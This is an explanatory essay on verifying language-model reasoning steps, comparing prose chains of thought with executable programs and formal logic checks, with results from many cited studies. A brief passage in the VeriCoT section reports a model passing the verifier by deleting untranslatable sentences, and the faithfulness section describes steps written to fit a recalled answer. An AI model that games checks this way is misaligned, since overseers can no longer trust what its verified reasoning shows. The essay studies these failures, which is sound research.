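# Checking the Reasoning Steps of Language Models by Execution and by Reading

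## Reasoning steps and what a check can establish

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, after training on a very large body of writing. When a problem takes several stages to solve, the model can write out intermediate work before it answers. Each unit of that work, whether a sentence, an equation or a line of code, is a *reasoning step*.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "externalized reasoning" for steps that take an observable form, such as text, symbols or a record of the tools the model used. An observer can inspect, check or reuse these steps, but can't do so with work that stays inside the model's internal states. What a check can establish depends a good deal on the form of the steps. A computer can run steps written as a program, while steps written in prose need a reader. A small word problem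 shows the difference.

### One problem, two forms

A shop receives 12 crates of 8 bottles. Five bottles break in all, and the shop sells the rest at $3 each. How much money does it take in?

A model working in prose might write:

> The shop receives 12 × 8 = 96 bottles. Five of them break, so 96 − 5 = 91 remain. At $3 each, they bring in 91 × 3 = $273.

This is a *chain of thought* (CoT), intermediate reasoning in natural language. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such chains by placing a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, with the reasoning before each answer. The model then imitated the pattern on a new question. In a chain of thought, the model itself reads the problem, picks the operations and supplies every value. It wrote the 96 above the same way it wrote the words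 around it, without a calculator.

The same solution as a Python program:

```python
crates = 12
bottles_per_crate = 8
broken_bottles = 5
price = 3

bottles_to_sell = crates * bottles_per_crate - broken_bottles
revenue = bottles_to_sell * price
print(revenue)
```

An interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions, runs these lines and prints 273. The model never wrote the numbers 96 and 91. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) named this form of reasoning. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) developed nearly the same method at the same time and called it "program-aided language models". The term *program of thought* (PoT) fits both.

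Both groups gave the variables descriptive names. The program would still yield 273 if the variables were called `a`, `b` and `c`, but for a person checking it, the names are often the only record of how the model interpreted each number. Gao and colleagues also let the model write comments in ordinary sentences between the lines of code. Python skips comments, so running the program doesn't check them.

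The boundaries between steps are partly a convention. For the same arithmetic, the prose solution has three sentences and the program has seven lines of code. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) describe splitting solutions at sentences, at blank lines, or wherever a second model places a break. "The error is in step 2" can therefore refer to a whole sentence in one study and a single equation in another.

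### Three kinds of error

Suppose a model answers $108, reasoning that each crate holds 8 bottles and 5 break, so 3 are left per crate, and 12 × 3 × 3 = 108. The arithmetic is correct, and the plan would be too if the shop had lost five bottles from every crate, but it lost five in all. A step that misstates the problem is a *grounding error*.

Another model answers $283, from 12 × 8 × 3 − 5. It takes every number correctly from the problem but subtracts five bottles from 288 dollars. This is an *inference error*, which means reaching a wrong conclusion from correct facts or using the wrong operation. Omitting a necessary step is also an inference error, as when a model stops at 91 and gives that as the takings.

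The answer $279 is wrong because the first multiplication gives 12 × 8 as 98 instead of 96. The later steps are correct given the 98, since 98 − 5 is 93 and 93 × 3 is 279. A step that sets up the right operation but gets the wrong value is a *computation error*.

| Error | Faulty working | Answer | Can it survive in a program that runs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | 12 × (8 − 5) × 3 | 108 | Yes |
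| Inference | 12 × 8 × 3 − 5 | 283 | Yes |
| Computation | 12 × 8 = 98 | 279 | Only if the model types in 98 itself |

The line `crates * (bottles_per_crate - broken_bottles) * price` is legal Python, and the interpreter prints 108. It would also subtract 5 bottles from 288 dollars, because both are plain numbers in this program. The interpreter guarantees only that it carries out the operations as written. This rules out an arithmetic error such as 12 × 8 = 98, unless the model does the multiplication itself and writes `bottles = 98` into the code.

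Prose with a calculator falls between the two forms. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained models to mark the calculations in their prose solutions so that a calculator could fill in the results. In the bottle problem, this would remove the incorrect 98 but would not correct the misread breakage or the subtraction from dollars.

Researchers classify reasoning errors differently. Chen and colleagues sorted their programs' failures into "value grounding" errors, where a variable gets the wrong value from the source, and "logic generation" errors, where the variables are right but the procedure is wrong. They have no category for bad arithmetic, presumably because the interpreter does the arithmetic. Lee and Hockenmaier separated groundedness, which concerns the information in the question, from validity, which covers both faulty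 inference and faulty calculation. Wei and colleagues classified wrong chains by what would fix them: a calculator, a different number in an equation, one more step, or a substantial rewrite.

Some mistakes are hard to classify. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a woman coaches for 15 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, at $30 an hour. The model multiplied 15 by 30 and called the result hours. One checker could reasonably call that a misplaced fact, and another a wrong operation. Even the 108 is ambiguous if the model writes only the expression, because a model that had understood the breakage could still have subtracted it in the wrong place. A sentence reading "5 break in each crate" or a variable called `broken_per_crate` would resolve the ambiguity.

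### From question to steps to answer

In *Towards Better Understanding of Program-of-Thought Reasoning in Cross-Lingual and Multilingual Environments*, Payoungkhamdee, Tuchinda and colleagues (2025) represent program-of-thought reasoning as Q → R → A. The model turns the question (Q) into reasoning steps (R), and the interpreter turns the steps into an answer (A).

Grounding errors and inference errors both occur between Q and R. In a grounding error, the model misstates a fact from the question, such as writing "five per crate" for "five in all". In an inference error, it states the fact correctly but sets up the wrong calculation. Computation errors occur between R and A, a step the interpreter carries out in a program of thought. In a chain of thought, the model does both steps itself and writes the values into the reasoning as it goes, so a person reading the solution has to check every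 sentence for all three kinds of error. Someone reading a program can leave the multiplication to the interpreter and concentrate on whether the program multiplies the right things.

Different checks cover different parts of the reasoning from question to answer. Running the program establishes what answer follows from the steps. Comparing 283 with the 273 in an answer key shows that something went wrong but not where. Someone or something still has to compare the steps with the question to find out whether they fit, in code as well as in prose.

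### What verifiability means

*Verifiability* is how reliably, and with how much effort, a checker can tell whether a step is right. The checker may be a person, another model or software, and a step that is easy for one of them to check can be practically impossible for another. Four quantities describe how well a check works.

The share of *errors caught* is the fraction of solutions containing an error that the checker flags. It means little without the rate of *false alarms*, the fraction of correct solutions that the checker flags, because a checker that flags every solution catches every error.

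A checker's warnings are less useful when errors are rarer. In an invented example, a checker catches 75% of faulty solutions and raises false alarms on 10% of correct ones. If 20 of 100 solutions are faulty, it flags 15 faulty solutions and 8 correct ones, so about a third of its warnings are mistaken. If a better model produces only 4 faulty solutions in 100, the same checker flags 3 of them and about 10 correct ones, so roughly three in four warnings are mistaken.

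*Error localisation* means identifying the step where an error lies, not just reporting that the solution contains one. Two prompts in *FAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, show the difference. One asks a checking model to mark a whole solution "True" or "False". The other splits the solution into numbered paragraphs and asks for the number of the earliest one with an error, or −1 if there is none. (Both prompts also supply the correct final answer, which a checker in ordinary use would often lack.) The $279 solution shows why the prompt asks for the earliest error. The step 98 − 5 = 93 adds no new mistake, and its result is wrong only because it uses the incorrect 98. An auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also warns checkers that steps after the first flaw may be unreliable because they can depend on it.

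Checks also differ in the time and skill they require. Running the bottle program takes a fraction of a second and no expertise. Judging whether `broken_bottles` should be subtracted from each crate or from the total takes someone who can read a little Python and has the question in front of them. A reader checking the prose solution needs no Python but has to redo the multiplications.

### Accuracy, legibility and faithfulness

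Verifiability is different from answer accuracy, which is the share of problems on which a model's final answer matches the key. A solution can reach the correct answer through wrong steps. If a model writes 12 × 8 = 98, then 98 − 5 = 91, then 91 × 3 = 273, the first two steps are wrong, but the second error cancels the first and the final answer is correct. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several other ways this can happen. A model may wrongly find x = −5 when x is 5, on a question that asks only for the absolute value of x. It may also write the correct expression after muddled working that does not support it, which is the "miracle step" of the title. Cobbe and colleagues ran into this problem early because they labelled solutions as correct or incorrect by the final answer alone, and they acknowledged that some solutions with flawed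 reasoning would pass. A model can also become more accurate without writing steps that are easier to check.

*Legibility* is how easily a given reader can follow the steps, whether or not they are correct. A shopkeeper who has never seen code may not understand the one-line program `print((12*8-5)*3)`, even though it is right. The same shopkeeper can easily follow the prose that leads to the wrong answer, $108. Legible steps usually take less effort to check.

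*Faithfulness* is whether the written steps reflect what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose the model's training data included the bottle problem and its answer. The model could recall 273 and then write three correct sentences that lead to it. A checker would be right to approve every step, but it would not show how the model got 273. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that a step agrees with the question or the earlier steps. That meaning is close to groundedness and validity, and is not the one used here.

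### The test problems, model size and low-resource languages

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from problems like the one about bottles. Cobbe and colleagues had people write GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in English. About 7,500 are for training and the rest are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps to solve, nearly always with basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them, and estimated that fewer than 2% contain errors serious enough to break the problem. The reference solutions are in prose, partly because people can more easily interpret what a model writes in natural language, according to OpenAI, where Cobbe and colleagues worked.

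*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, for which professional translators manually translated the first 250 GSM8K test problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. They kept Arabic numerals for the answers. One problem changes a language's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, so small gaps between languages deserve little weight.

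The translations also contain errors. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a German version in which "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", which changes the calculation. An error like this builds a misreading into the question itself. If a translator of the bottle problem had turned "in all" into "in each crate", the correct response would be 108, but the answer key would still give 273. The software that extracts a model's final number can also make mistakes. One commonly used script converts the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, to 2. Peter and colleagues released a corrected set, MGSM-Rev2, for which they also reworded 22 of the English questions, but earlier studies used the original.

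*Model size* means the number of parameters, the numerical values set during training. Wei and colleagues worked with models from a few hundred million parameters up to the 540 billion of Google's PaLM. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues used much smaller ones, of 7, 8 and 13 billion. OpenAI had not published sizes for the GPT-3 models it offered to outside researchers, so Wei and colleagues gave presumed values, and the MGSM study ordered the models alphabetically by name. Models also seldom differ only in size. Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two of the models that Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared, both have 7 billion parameters, but CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 specialised for programming. All of these models are now several generations old.

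A *low-resource language* is one with little text in a model's training data. The MGSM study reports that PaLM's training text was 78% English and 0.38% Japanese, but only 0.04% Thai, 0.02% Telugu, 0.006% Bengali and 0.005% Swahili. It counts languages above 0.1% as high-resource and calls these last four "underrepresented". Other researchers classify languages similarly but don't always give a threshold. Peter and colleagues name Swahili and Telugu as low-resource, and *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) treats Japanese as a typical high-resource language and Swahili as a typical low-resource one. The label has little to do with the number of speakers, since Bengali has more than 200 million.

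## Checking program steps by running them

The prompt for a program of thought resembles the one for a chain of thought, but its worked examples contain programs instead of prose solutions. Chen and colleagues used four to eight of these, with more for harder tasks. The example programs store their result in a variable with a fixed name, such as `ans`, but the prompt omits the result because the interpreter will compute it. The new question comes last, and the model writes a program for it. A script then runs the program and reads the value of `ans`. For the bottle problem, the model might write the same lines as before with `ans = revenue` at the end, and the script would read 273.

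Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing it. They noted that a script could also run the code piece by piece and feed each result back to the model, but they used the simpler procedure.

Chen and colleagues also tried prompts with an instruction and no examples. The models sometimes put their reasoning into comments instead of code, so the researchers lowered the probability of `#`, the character that begins a comment. Because a model can write harmful code, such as a line that deletes a directory, they allowed only a fixed set of modules. They acknowledged that this might be too restrictive for other kinds of task.

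### The 2022 experiments

Both groups mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They gave it examples containing either prose reasoning or programs and compared the resulting answers.

| Experiment | Test | CoT (% correct) | Programs (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 23.1 | 61.2 |
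| Chen and colleagues | GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | FinQA (company financial reports) | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of seven tests | 56.7 | 68.9 |

Programs helped most where the numbers were large. FinQA questions often involve figures in the millions, and CoT scored 24 points lower than programs there, even though Chen and colleagues accepted its answers if they were within 0.1% of the correct value. With the later GPT-4, programs still scored higher on GSM8K, at 97.2% compared with 92.0% for CoT.

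To make GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K test question with a random integer of up to seven digits. They compared 25 of the model's prose solutions to these new questions with its solutions to the originals. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that the model mostly failed at the arithmetic rather than being confused by the larger numbers. Putting large numbers in the CoT examples raised the model's score by only half a point.

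The GSM-Hard answer key tilts the comparison towards programs, though, because Gao and colleagues produced most of it with their own method. They took programs that had answered the original questions correctly, changed a number in each, and ran them to get the new answers. A program that had been right by luck would put a wrong answer in the key, and their method could then score a point by writing the same program again. They checked 25 programs by hand and found no such case, and I doubt that this problem explains much of a 38-point gap.

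Gao and colleagues tested how much of the advantage comes from the interpreter by removing it and having the model write the program and then the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, slightly above the 19.7% for answering with no reasoning. They concluded that the benefit comes mainly from the interpreter. But the test was harsh, because the model had to go from a finished program to the final number without writing down the values in between, which it would do in a chain of thought.

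Chen and colleagues also tested CoT with a calculator, which raised Codex's GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They attributed the small gain to the rigid way the calculator's results were inserted into the prose, which left many calculations uncorrected. It is therefore unclear how much of the programs' advantage comes from better arithmetic and how much from better planning when the model writes code.

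Variable names also affected accuracy. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive names in the examples with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below CoT. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.6% to 60.2%. Renaming variables doesn't change what the interpreter computes, so the model must have written worse programs. When the examples used a single expression, like `(12*8-5)*3`, accuracy was lower still, at 47.8% in Gao and colleagues' test. Code with named intermediate steps was therefore more accurate, but neither experiment measured whether people could check it more easily.

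### What a successful run certifies

If a program runs to the end and returns a number, we know that the interpreter parsed the code, every name on the lines that ran had a value, and every operation could handle the data it received. The number also follows from the values and operations in the code, apart from small rounding errors. Lines that did not run have passed only the syntax check. If a program treats orders above 100 bottles differently, a run with 96 bottles does not test the code for those larger orders.

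Running the program does not establish that the 12, 8, 5 and 3 came from the right places in the question, that the program combines them correctly, or that `ans` holds the quantity the question asks for. If the last line were `ans = bottles_to_sell`, the script would read 91 with no error message. Some inference errors do stop a program, for example by making it divide by zero or add a number to text.

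But a program can run without an error and still return an absurd result. One GSM-Hard question describes a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. Following the question's instructions gives −46,593,607 yellow cars, and the interpreter would print that like any other number.

*Python is Not Always the Best Choice* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often programs fail visibly and how often they fail silently. Luo, Zhu and colleagues tested four models on 4,415 school-level word problems, including the GSM8K set, and on 4,469 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives their results for Python. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of completed runs that returned a wrong answer.

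| Model and test | Correct (%) | Ran but wrong (%) | Failed to run (%) | Completed runs that were wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, word problems | 80.8 | 15.6 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Deepseek Coder, word problems | 67.3 | 30.1 | 2.6 | 31 |
| Code Llama, word problems | 65.1 | 32.1 | 2.7 | 33 |
| Starcoder, word problems | 43.1 | 53.7 | 3.2 | 55 |
| ChatGPT, MATH | 39.7 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 36 |
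| Deepseek Coder, MATH | 32.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 60 |
| Code Llama, MATH | 23.1 | 57.0 | 19.9 | 71 |
| Starcoder, MATH | 15.8 | 60.7 | 23.6 | 79 |

On word problems, failed runs revealed only 6% to 19% of the unsuccessful solutions, depending on the model. The rest ran but returned a plausible-looking wrong answer. On MATH, failed runs revealed more of the unsuccessful solutions, between 26% and 62%. These models are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on problems like these, so the percentages should not be applied to them, although the cause of the silent errors does not depend on a model's age.

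"Failed to run" also covers several kinds of failure. About half of ChatGPT's Python failures on word problems were outputs that the scoring script could not read as an answer, about a third were undefined variables or functions, and only about a tenth were syntax errors. A program can therefore fail because of a small slip even when its plan is correct.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. They found that 47% of the programs had the wrong value in a variable, 33% had the wrong logic and 15% had both. In the remaining 5%, they thought the model's answer was correct. It makes sense to start checking such a program with the assignments at the top, because they look too simple to be wrong and the interpreter accepts any number there.

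### The choice of programming language

Most research on programs of thought uses Python, but the choice of programming language can affect the answer. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a question sets today's date as the last day of the first quarter of 2008 and asks for the date a year earlier. Python's standard tool for date differences, `timedelta`, has no unit for years, so the model subtracted 365 days. Because 2008 was a leap year, this gives 1 April 2007 instead of 31 March. The programs in R and JavaScript subtracted a year directly and gave the correct date.

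Luo and colleagues compared Python with R, C++, Java and JavaScript. ChatGPT's average accuracy over five tasks was between 69.1% and 71.0% in every language. But on the 369 date questions, it scored 46.6% in Python and 55.0% in both R and JavaScript. No language was best for every task or every model.

How much a checker can learn from a completed run also depends on the programming language. On MATH, ChatGPT was more accurate in Java than in Python, at 42.7% against 39.7%. Far fewer of its Java programs failed to run, 15.4% against 37.5%, but many more returned a wrong answer. About half of the completed Java runs were wrong, compared with 36% of the completed Python runs. The other three models showed the same pattern with smaller differences. I would have expected the opposite, since Java's compiler checks the types of variables before the program starts. Luo and colleagues don't explain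 why the check was weaker in Java even though accuracy was higher.

### Assertions inside a program

A programmer can add further checks to a program with *assertions*, conditions that must hold at a given point. In Python, `assert` followed by a condition stops the program if the condition is false. The line `assert yellow_cars >= 0` would have stopped the bumper car program.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) studies executable checkpoint specifications, which are assertions placed between the stages of a program. In one example, a program that merges overlapping intervals should first sort them by start, but a bug makes it sort them by end. Given the intervals 10–20 and 1–100, it returns 10–100 instead of 1–100. An assertion after the sorting step checks that each start is no larger than the next. It fails on this input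 and stops the program just after the faulty line, which shows where the error is.

In the bottle problem, an assertion can catch the misreading in which five bottles break in every crate:

```python
unbroken = crates * (bottles_per_crate - broken_bottles)
assert unbroken + 5 == 96
```

The first line gives 36 unbroken bottles. Since 36 + 5 is 41, the program stops before returning $108. The correct program gives 91 unbroken bottles and passes.

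But the model that misread the question may also write the assertion. It would then expect 12 × 5 broken bottles and might write this instead:

```python
assert unbroken + 12*5 == 96
```

Now 36 + 60 is 96, so the wrong program passes. The same line would stop the correct program, because 91 + 60 is 151. An assertion compares one part of a program with another statement about it, so it helps only if that statement does not contain the same mistake.

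Other assertions need less understanding of the story. The shop sells every bottle for $3, so its revenue must be a multiple of 3. Checking this would catch the wrong answer $283, which comes from subtracting five bottles from 288 dollars, but would miss the wrong answer $108.

Models are rather poor at writing useful assertions. Le-Anh and colleagues measured "correctness", how often an assertion holds when a correct program runs, and "completeness", the share of faulty programs it rejects, counting only those in which the bug could affect the assertion. Low correctness means false alarms. Some assertions were too weak to reject anything, such as one requiring a list's length to be at least zero. Others required something that a correct program had not yet done.

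They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models, to do better. A teacher model proposed assertions for programs that had passed more than 30 tests. The training system ran these assertions on the original programs and on copies that each had a one-line bug. It kept a program with its assertions only if the assertions always held on the original and each assertion that could be tested against buggy copies rejected at least 90% of those copies.

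| Model | Correctness before → after | Completeness before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 |

These are large gains in errors caught, but false alarms remain a problem, especially for the smallest model, whose assertions still failed more often than they held on correct programs. The benefit was also smaller when the models had to decide whether a whole program was correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

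The selection procedure also depends on a program known to be correct and a set of tests for it, and a new word problem comes with neither. A trained model may have learned where to put an assertion and how to phrase it, but its assertions about the bottles still come from its own reading of the question.

### Running steps to select training data

Researchers can also run steps to decide which solutions a model should learn from. In rStar-Math (Guan and colleagues, January 2025), a small model writes each step as an explanation together with Python code. The system runs the code as it goes and discards steps whose code fails. It also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations from each partial solution and favours the steps that tend to lead to the right answer.

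*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, describes the resulting solutions as "verified" step by step. Execution alone can't support that claim, because a wrong step such as `unbroken = 12 * (8 - 5)` runs without error. The search may still discard this step, since few continuations from 36 bottles will reach $273, but only if the problem's answer is already known. A wrong step that leads to the right answer can pass both execution and the search.

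Guan and colleagues started from 747,000 mathematics problems and repeated the process four times. Each round improved both the model that wrote the steps and a process reward model, which scores them. According to the survey, a model with 7 billion parameters then reached 90.0% on MATH and solved 53.3% of problems from AIME, an American competition exam. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from running the code.

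### Agreement between separate attempts

Another way to use execution is to compare a program's result with an answer that the model reached in prose. Prose and programs tend to fail differently. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prose solution that calculates 53 − 35 as 8, and a program that divides where it should take a remainder. If the prose and the program give the same answer, neither kind of mistake is likely.

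Saparkhan and colleagues used this to save computation. A common way to improve accuracy is *self-consistency*, in which a model solves the same problem many times, often 40, and takes the most frequent answer. Their method instead draws one CoT answer and one PoT answer and stops if they match. Across five test sets and five models, 78.6% of problems needed only those two attempts.

When a CoT answer and a PoT answer agreed, the answer was "safe" at least 99% of the time for every model. Saparkhan and colleagues call an answer safe if it is correct *or* if the full set of 40 attempts would also have given a wrong answer. If the model misreads the bottle problem every time, for example, $108 counts as safe. The 99% figure therefore means that stopping early loses almost no accuracy compared with sampling 40 times, not that 99% of the matching answers are correct.

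As a check on steps, comparing the prose and program answers mainly catches errors that occur in only one of them. A prose answer of $279, from the faulty 12 × 8 = 98, would differ from the program's $273, but if both made the same mistake and gave $108, the comparison would miss it. A mismatch also doesn't show which attempt is wrong or where. Comparing intermediate values, such as 98 in the prose and 96 in the program, might settle this, but only when both attempts follow the same plan. In the bus timetable problem that Saparkhan and colleagues use as an illustration, the prose works with minutes past the hour and the program with minutes past midnight, so their intermediate values don't match.

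Programs in different languages can be compared in the same way. Luo and colleagues had models solve each problem in five languages and took a vote among the answers. ChatGPT averaged 77.4% this way, against 72.8% for a vote among five Python programs. They attribute the difference to models' tendency to make the same errors when they try a problem several times in one language.

In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) tested models on variants of GSM8K and MATH problems that kept the underlying structure but changed the surface. Accuracy dropped substantially for all of the models. The researchers then trained models on programs of thought to try to help them learn the structure. The models became more consistent across variants, but the gap in accuracy did not shrink significantly. Zhou and colleagues call this "consistency without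 correctness" and suggest that the models had learned to reproduce solution templates. If a model returns a matching program when a question is reworded, that is therefore weak evidence that the program is correct, particularly if the model was trained in this way, because it may be repeating the same error.

### Tasks without a numerical answer

Execution may suit only problems whose answers a computer can calculate. Chen and colleagues expected programs to be a poor choice for commonsense questions and tested only numerical ones.

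Gao and colleagues also used programs for questions outside arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 86.3% with CoT to 95.1% on questions about the order of coloured objects on a table, and from 79.2% to 93.3% on questions about a table of data about penguins. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer DeepSeek models and found smaller differences. Programs were more accurate than prose on the penguin questions, by 97.3% to 91.3%, and about equally accurate on the coloured objects. Prose was more accurate on questions about dates, by 82.4% to 79.4%, chiefly because the programs left out an end date that ordinary usage would count.

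A program can answer many questions that don't look like calculations, but running it may not check the difficult part. One of Gao and colleagues' examples asks how many vegetables there are in a list that also contains a chair, two tables and three fridges. The model writes out the vegetables and their quantities, and the interpreter adds them up to 7. If the model had left out the cabbage, the interpreter would still have added up the rest correctly, but the total would have been wrong.

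*MuSR* (2023) is a set of reasoning problems built around short stories. In one task, the reader has to assign people to jobs using hints about their abilities and how well they get along. In the program-aided version, the model turns these hints into scores, and the program adds up the scores for each possible team. The addition is reliable, but the model makes all the judgements itself when it chooses the scores from its own reading of the story.

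A program may also leave the last step of a problem to the model. For a multiple-choice problem about two trains that set off at 11 am, Chen and colleagues' program returned 2.05 hours, and the model then had to convert this to a clock time in prose. The trains meet at 1:03 pm. A model that read 2.05 hours as two hours and five minutes would answer 1:05, and running the program would not reveal the mistake.

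I think the objection is partly right but puts the limit in the wrong place. How much running a program can check depends on how much of the reasoning the program carries out and how much the model has already worked out and typed in as values. An ordinary Python program can carry out little of an argument made of statements instead of quantities, though a logic solver or proof assistant can check such an argument once a person or a model has translated it into a formal language.

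## Checking prose steps by translating them into formal logic

*Formalisation* turns a statement in ordinary language into one that a solver or proof assistant accepts. To check a reasoning step this way, a language model first identifies the step's premises and conclusion. It then writes them in a formal language, and other software tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

### One step of the bottle problem

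The prose solution to the bottle problem contains the step "Five of them break, so 96 − 5 = 91 remain." It concludes that 91 bottles remain. One premise, that 96 bottles arrived, comes from the sentence before. Another, that five broke, comes from the question. The step also relies on something it leaves unsaid, that the bottles remaining are the bottles received minus the broken ones. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, the step might look like this:

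```lean
theorem bottles_remaining
    (received broken remaining : Int)
    (h1 : received = 96)
    (h2 : broken = 5)
    (h3 : remaining = received - broken) :
    remaining = 91 := by
  omega
```

The lines labelled `h1` to `h3` are the premises, and `remaining = 91` is the conclusion. The last line, `omega`, runs a built-in Lean procedure for whole-number arithmetic that searches for a proof. Lean is a *proof assistant*, which means that a person or a program supplies a proof and a small trusted part of the software, the kernel, checks every inference in it.

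A *solver* such as Z3 instead searches for values that make a set of statements true together. To test this step, a script gives Z3 the three premises and the opposite of the conclusion, that `remaining` is not 91. No values fit, so the conclusion follows. If the step had claimed that 93 bottles remain, Z3 would find that the claim and the premises cannot all be true. Without `h3`, the claim of 91 would be possible but would not follow, because nothing would connect `remaining` to the other numbers.

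Whether a formal check catches a misreading of the question depends on where the translator gets its premises. Suppose a solution wrongly assumes that five bottles break in every crate and concludes that 12 × (8 − 5) = 36 bottles remain. If the translator takes its premises from the solution, it will repeat that assumption, and Lean will accept a proof that 36 remain. If it takes them from the question and interprets the question correctly, the proof will fail, exposing a grounding error that a successful program run would not reveal.

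### Finding the unstated premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) built *VeriCoT*, a system that searches for premises a chain of thought leaves out. It goes through the chain in order and keeps a list of the statements established so far. For each step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a formula in first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and the relations between them. Z3 then tests whether the formula contradicts the list or follows from it. If it does neither, the model proposes further premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system translates these too, drops any that conflict with the list, and runs the test again.

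In their example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to check is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The list contains his birth year but nothing about ages. The model supplies the missing rule, that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step then follows.

A step can fail because it contradicts the list, because the model finds no premises that support it ("ungrounded"), or because the model can't translate it. The claim "Charlie is at most 15" is consistent with the age rule, since a person can be both at most 18 and at most 15, although Feng and colleagues write that it would contradict the rule. Z3 would find the claim unsupported unless another premise set a minimum age. The step fails either way, but the label affects what a reader looks for.

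They tested the system on 400 puzzles with small sets of invented facts and rules (ProofWriter), 340 biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ), and 367 questions about tax law (SARA). A chain passed only if every step passed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Test | Chains that passed (%) | Correct answers, passed chains (%) | Correct answers, all chains (%) | Wrong-answer chains rejected (%) | Right-answer chains rejected (%) |
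| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 88.8 | 43.9 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 78.5 | 73.8 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 83.5 |

The system rejected most chains that led to wrong answers, but on the biomedical and tax questions it also rejected most chains that led to right ones. On BioASQ, knowing that a chain had passed raised the chance that its answer was correct by only three percentage points.

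Some of these rejections were justified. One ProofWriter chain correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but claimed along the way that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. The system marked that step as ungrounded, and the claim was false, since the rabbit also eats a dog in the puzzle. Because Feng and colleagues compared verdicts with final answers rather than with labelled steps, their figures don't show how many rejections were false alarms.

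Without the search for premises, the pass rates fell sharply, to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Most chains evidently rely on premises they don't state, and a passing chain is only as sound as the premises the model adds. A second model judged 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the test.

Feng and colleagues also showed the model its failed steps and asked it to revise them. The pass rate rose by about 12 points on average, but answer accuracy changed by less than two points on each test. Sometimes the model made its reasoning easier to verify by deleting a sentence that the system couldn't translate.

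### Proving steps in Lean

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate each step of mathematical reasoning into a Lean theorem. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write proofs, then tried up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ended in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

Some of the theorems cover claims that an ordinary program could only test on examples. In one problem, a step contains the claim that the expression |x + 4| · |x − 1| + |x + 4| · |x + 5| equals zero if and only if x + 4 = 0. The Lean proof establishes this for every real number, which a Python program could not do even by trying a million values of x.

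Liu and colleagues measured how often each stage worked on solutions by Llama 3.1 to 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements. They report this share as 72.2%, but the counts give 70.6%. The prover proved 25,017 of these statements, or 81.2%, so about 57% of all steps were proved.

A missing proof was weak evidence of an error. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover failed to prove. Some overlap is unavoidable because a solution with a wrong answer can contain many correct steps. But a proof attempt can also fail on a correct step because the translation is wrong or the prover isn't good enough. Liu and colleagues consider the results too noisy to score single steps, so the system does not reliably locate errors.

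Instead, they trained a small neural network to predict from the sequence of states whether a solution was correct. They combined its score with a process reward model's score to pick the best of five solutions.

| Method on 500 MATH problems | Llama 3.1 (% correct) | GPT-4o (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One solution | 49.1 | 76.9 |
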